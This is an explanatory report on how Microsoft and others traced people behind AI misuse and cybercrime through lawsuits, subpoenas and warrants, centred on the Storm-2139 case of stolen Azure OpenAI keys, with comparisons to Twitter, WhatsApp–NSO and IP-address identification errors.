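Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is one of the best-documented attempts to trace AI misuse through the courts. The group allegedly used stolen API keys to make sexual images of celebrities with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024, and 70 days later it named four. Court orders helped Microsoft identify them, as did members of the group, who began blaming each other as soon as the case became public.

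### How the Storm-2139 case unfolded

Microsoft started with its own logs. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images. Each request included an identifier for the customer whose key it used, so Microsoft was able to identify the victims from the logs. They included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Azure OpenAI keeps prompts and images for no more than 30 days, and Microsoft didn't sue until nearly five months after the discovery, so it presumably saved the evidence it needed during the summer.

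Nobody could tell from the keys who had stolen them, but the group had left other traces. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the first complaint identified the ten defendants by their websites, the stolen keys and tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group's traffic to Azure passed through Cloudflare, which relays internet connections, and it saved the images on a server with an AWS address in Virginia. Cloudflare and AWS should have had customer records for those accounts, though the group might have stolen the accounts as well as the API keys.

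The court let Microsoft take over one of the group's websites. Microsoft also won early discovery of other companies' records and took steps to preserve evidence at the places that hosted the group's systems. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's amended complaint followed on 27 February. The table shows what Microsoft alleged about each person in that complaint.

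| Person | Alleged part | Name | Apparent location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fiz" (Doe 1) | Ran the service | Published | Iran |
| "Drago" | Ran the service | Published | United Kingdom |
| "cg-dot" | Ran the service | Published | Hong Kong |
| "Asakuri" | Ran the service | Published | Vietnam |
| Doe 2 | Ran the service | Known but withheld | Illinois |
| "Sekrit" (Doe 3) | Ran the service | Not given | Austria |
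| Does 4 to 7 | Made harmful images | Aliases only | Not given in the complaint |
| Does 8 to 10 | Used the service without permission | No name or alias | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark |

The complaint doesn't give countries for Does 4 to 7, but Microsoft's announcement of the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, includes a chart of where the company believed the group's users were. The complaint's list had grown to 13 people because Microsoft had discovered new users. Microsoft had also corrected at least one apparent mistake. CyberScoop reports that the first complaint placed at least three of the people running the service outside the United States, but Doe 2 turned out to live in Illinois.

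### Where the names came from

Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for what it learned about the first three defendants, but doesn't say which facts came from which. Records from other companies probably helped identify them. The complaint doesn't use the phrase for Drago, cg-dot or Asakuri, and it gives no source for their names.

The seized website was a second source of evidence, because Microsoft redirected its traffic to Microsoft's own servers, where investigators could analyse it. Such a server can record the IP address and time of each connection. These records are more useful for finding the site's users than the people who ran it, who would have noticed the seizure and could have stayed away.

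The last row of the table fits this explanation. The complaint gives a country but no alias for each of Does 8 to 10, as one would expect if Microsoft had found them through IP addresses. Microsoft hasn't confirmed this, and an IP address from a proxy service could point to the wrong country.

The third source was the group itself. On 11 January, the day after the filings became public, an anonymous 4chan user discussed Fiz's real name. Lyons reported in The Register in February 2025 that, according to Microsoft's court filings, this post was at least part of how Fiz's identity came out. Microsoft's announcement includes a screenshot in which the poster says that Fiz had leaked the name through two programming tools, Git and Replit. Git attaches an author's name and email address to every saved change, and programmers often forget to hide them.

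Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile under the same first name. The profile described a student in Iran and had no posts or followers. The profile alone is weak evidence, because anyone can create one in someone else's name. Microsoft owns both LinkedIn and GitHub, so it may have been able to compare the profile with account records, but it doesn't mention doing so.

Suspected members also wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. One emailed them on 11 January, telling them to look for Drago. Another message accused Drago and Asakuri of selling access and gave the address of a server on the chat service Discord. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes the sender as saying that the people Microsoft was suing "don't even sell anything". Someone trying to shift the blame might exaggerate or lie, but the message named particular accounts and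 websites that Microsoft could check against its own logs or by asking the companies concerned for records.

Forum users or informants had therefore pointed to three of the four people Microsoft named. For the fourth, cg-dot, the complaint cites a GitHub page under that alias. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that Microsoft credited the website seizure with helping to uncover the participants. That seems fair, but much of the benefit may have come from the panic the seizure caused rather than from the website's traffic. The panic also led members of the group to post the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

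### What has happened since

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason. It was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and other countries.

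No arrest or judgment in the case appears to have become public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, describes the Storm-2139 seizure but no arrests, although it reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases. The names are still allegations, since no court seems to have tested whether Microsoft found the right people. The complaint says only that each person "appears to reside" in a particular country.

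Two cases on the same list went as far as arrests or prison sentences. Fake ONNX sold kits for stealing passwords, and Microsoft seized 240 of its web domains in November 2024. An Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a similar service, in September 2025, and arrests followed in Nigeria that December.

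In both cases, Microsoft had named a leading suspect when it announced the seizure. It said the RaccoonO365 group had accidentally revealed a cryptocurrency wallet, which helped identify the leader. Both groups also had members in countries that were willing to act. American prosecutors can't expect such cooperation from Iran, so Fiz might not face trial even if correctly identified.

### Fast orders and slow identifications

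Judges can approve early discovery within a day. In June 2026 Microsoft sued the operators of two pieces of malware that shared servers. Court documents collected in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show that the company filed the case on 10 June and won early discovery and a temporary order against the group's domains on 11 June. But its public notice of 24 June was still addressed to "Does 1 to 5". If subpoenaed companies take weeks to answer, a one-day court decision saves only a small part of the total time.

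The first company's records may also lead only to another company. In *Amazon.com Inc et al v. Does 1-20 et al* (2024), a U.S. District Court judge let Amazon seek account information from Microsoft and three cryptocurrency exchanges, Coinbase, Binance and MEXC. An email account may be under an invented name, but exchanges often check their customers' identities. The judge limited the requests to information that could help identify the defendants. If the records pointed to a fifth company, Amazon would have to ask the court again.

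Sometimes the hosting company is itself the suspect. RedVDS rented out cheap virtual machines that criminals used for fraud, with reported losses of about $70 million among American victims. *Microsoft moves against global cybercrime service linked to millions in fraud losses* (Chambers) reports that Microsoft sued in the United States and the United Kingdom to seize the company's domains and find out who ran and used the service. A list of RedVDS customers could help in many investigations. But a host that serves criminals has little reason to record their real names, so payments and login addresses might be the most useful records. In its list of operations, Microsoft says the seizure took RedVDS offline but doesn't report any arrests.

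A company can win its case without finding out who the defendants are. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two people it still couldn't name. Microsoft had brought the case in December 2019 against a hacking group it linked to North Korea, and had seized 50 of the group's domains. The judgment helped Microsoft keep control of the domains but did nothing to identify the hackers, so counting lawsuits won would overstate how often tracing succeeds.

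### Twitter's leaked source code

The closest legal parallel to a leak of model weights may be the leak of Twitter's source code. In March 2023, Twitter found that a GitHub user called "FreeSpeechEnthusiast" had posted parts of the code that ran its service. The user seemed to have posted it in early January, more than two months before.

On 24 March Twitter sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed the code the same day. Twitter then applied to a court clerk for a copyright subpoena to obtain the user's name, address, phone number, email address and IP addresses, and information about anyone who had downloaded the code. The clerk issued the subpoena within days, and GitHub had until 3 April to respond.

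GitHub would have sent its answer to Twitter, not the court, so the court file may not show what Twitter learned. If the person had signed up through a proxy with a throwaway email address, GitHub might have had little identifying information to provide. Twitter could still have compared the leaked files with its own records of which employees had opened them. A developer whose weights leaked could likewise combine the host's account records with its own access records. The list of downloaders would be less useful for finding the culprit, but it would show who else might have a copy.

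A subpoena issued by a court clerk doesn't guarantee that a website will reveal a user's name, because the website can challenge it before a judge. Twitter did this when a company tried to unmask an anonymous user who had posted photographs while mocking a wealthy investor. In June 2022 a federal judge in California sided with Twitter, because posting the photographs was probably fair use and the user had a right to speak anonymously. Someone who published a company's entire model would find it much harder to argue fair use, but a whistleblower who posted a few internal documents about the model might succeed.

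### WhatsApp's case against NSO Group

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, began with server addresses in WhatsApp's own logs. In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used its service to target about 1,400 phones, and it sued NSO that October. In a 2020 court filing, WhatsApp said that NSO had leased a server at QuadraNet, a hosting company in Los Angeles, and that more than 700 of the attacks had involved it. WhatsApp also cited a server at AWS.

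The QuadraNet lease is the sort of record investigators hope to get from a compute provider. It connected the attacks to a QuadraNet customer, NSO, which made the spyware. But NSO argued that it only supplied Pegasus and that the governments that bought it were responsible for its use, and the lease could not settle whether that was true.

Evidence from inside NSO was more useful. Its employees testified that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. WhatsApp also wanted the spyware's source code, but NSO offered only the code from the AWS server, and only for an Israeli citizen to view in Israel. The judge penalised NSO for this and ruled in December 2024 that it was liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

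More than five years passed between the lawsuit and the ruling on liability, even though WhatsApp had a named defendant from the start. A company that rents processors to train a harmful model might blame its customers, as NSO did. Investigators would then need testimony, contracts and internal messages to show who was in control.

### Warrants for AI chat records

In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Department of Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' addresses. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared two harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*.

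The agents didn't know which account had sent the prompts, so they asked OpenAI to identify it from the text. The warrant also covered the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment details, and OpenAI provided data. But the agents apparently didn't need the data to identify their suspect. Investigators instead used what the administrator had told the undercover agent about living in Germany and having family connections to the military.

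This is still a useful precedent for tracing an AI-enabled attack. If a victim's logs or malware contained an unusual prompt, investigators could ask the model provider which account had sent it. A long, odd prompt might match a single account, but thousands of people could have typed a short one such as "write a scanner in Python". A warrant based on a common prompt would expose many innocent users and be much easier to challenge.

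Whether the method works also depends on how the suspect uses the model. ChatGPT normally keeps a conversation in the user's account until the user deletes it, so a search months later may still find it. Malware and coding agents generally use an API, where the provider usually keeps records for only 30 days, so investigators of an attack would have less time than Homeland Security had in its case.

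OpenAI was already handing over data before this warrant became public. According to Forbes, the company received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and provided information on 132 accounts. Those figures don't show how many people the police identified or cleared. Police can sometimes get a suspect's conversations without asking the company. In Missouri in 2025, officers investigating vandalism to parked cars got permission to search a student's phone and found an incriminating conversation with ChatGPT. They had to find the suspect before they could get this evidence, as with an attacker's session logs.

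### When an IP address leads to the wrong person

Courts have tested IP addresses as evidence far more often in lawsuits over copying than in AI cases. *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-10*, a 2017 case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, shows the usual method. Microsoft had found that somebody at one IP address seemed to be activating its software illegally. It sued ten unnamed people over that address, and a judge let it seek early discovery from Time Warner. An internet provider can normally supply only the name of whoever pays for the connection, who may not be the person who was using it.

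The name an internet provider supplies is often not that of the person responsible. In *Digital Sin v. Does 1–176*, a 2012 New York case about a pornographic film, the judge noted that the film company's own lawyer had estimated that 30% of the names from internet providers did not belong to the person who had shared the film. The estimate is rough and concerns home connections from more than a decade ago, but the lawyer had no reason to exaggerate the problem.

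American appeals courts have let investigators use an IP address to find someone to question, but have required more evidence before they accuse that person. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company had sued a man who ran an adult care home, where residents and visitors could use the internet connection. The Ninth Circuit held that paying for the connection wasn't enough to make him a plausible defendant. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2020), the appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed a film company to subpoena a subscriber's name, even though the subscriber might turn out to be innocent.

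Some errors happen before anyone contacts the internet provider. Companies such as MaxMind sell databases that estimate where IP addresses are. When MaxMind knew only that an address was in the United States, it used a point near the centre of the country, which was on a farm in Kansas. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that the database had placed more than 600 million addresses there, and that police and angry strangers had been visiting the farm for years. Microsoft's locations for Does 8 to 10 could be wrong in the same way if they came from a database rather than the internet providers' records.

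Typing mistakes can be just as harmful. Britain's watchdog for communications data has described police visiting innocent people's homes after someone copied an IP address incorrectly or confused two time zones. The same mistakes can mislead a cloud investigation because hosting companies reassign IP addresses between customers. If a victim's log uses Central European Time in winter and the hosting company's records use Universal Time, an investigator who doesn't convert the time will ask about a moment one hour too late and may get the next customer's name.

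A second record can catch many of these errors. Suppose that 30% of the names from IP addresses are wrong, along with 10% of the names from payment cards. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 3% of cases:

0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

Even then, the two records would usually give different names, so investigators would know that something was wrong. But both records can be wrong for the same reason. Someone who uses a flatmate's internet connection might also use the flatmate's card, and both records would then point to the innocent flatmate. Evidence from the account itself, such as a private message or a login from the suspect's workplace, would help investigators tell the suspect from the flatmate.

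### What the successful cases shared

Investigators made progress when they could start with a particular server, account, alias or piece of text. Microsoft had web addresses and GitHub pages, WhatsApp had the address of a server, and the Homeland Security agents had been talking to their suspect. None of them had to ask a cloud company for every customer who had done something similar, so their requests were narrow, which made it easier to persuade a judge and to check the answers.

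The suspects had also used the same identity for a long time or in several places. Fiz's alias appeared in a code repository's address and on the forums where other people discussed the name behind it. The dark web administrator had shared personal details over many conversations. Someone who opens one account, uploads one model and never returns would give investigators far fewer chances to find a mistake. Most of the makers in 10a Labs' catalogue had published only one model.

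Publicity worked in Microsoft's favour against Storm-2139 because the group's members knew each other's aliases and had reasons to inform on each other. Someone working alone would have no partners to worry about, and publicity could easily prompt them to start deleting files. In that situation, investigators would do better to keep the case sealed until they had preserved the records.

The cases that ended in prison or damages had a named suspect early. Subpoenas seem to have been more useful for confirming and extending leads than for producing them, although companies are more likely to publicise cases in which they found someone.

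No one in these cases used cloud records to trace a harmful model to the person who trained it. Storm-2139 misused models that OpenAI had trained, and Twitter was looking for someone who had leaked code. Investigators could follow Twitter's example and ask a model-sharing site who uploaded a file. To show that the uploader also trained the model, they would still need records of the training job or evidence from the uploader's computer.
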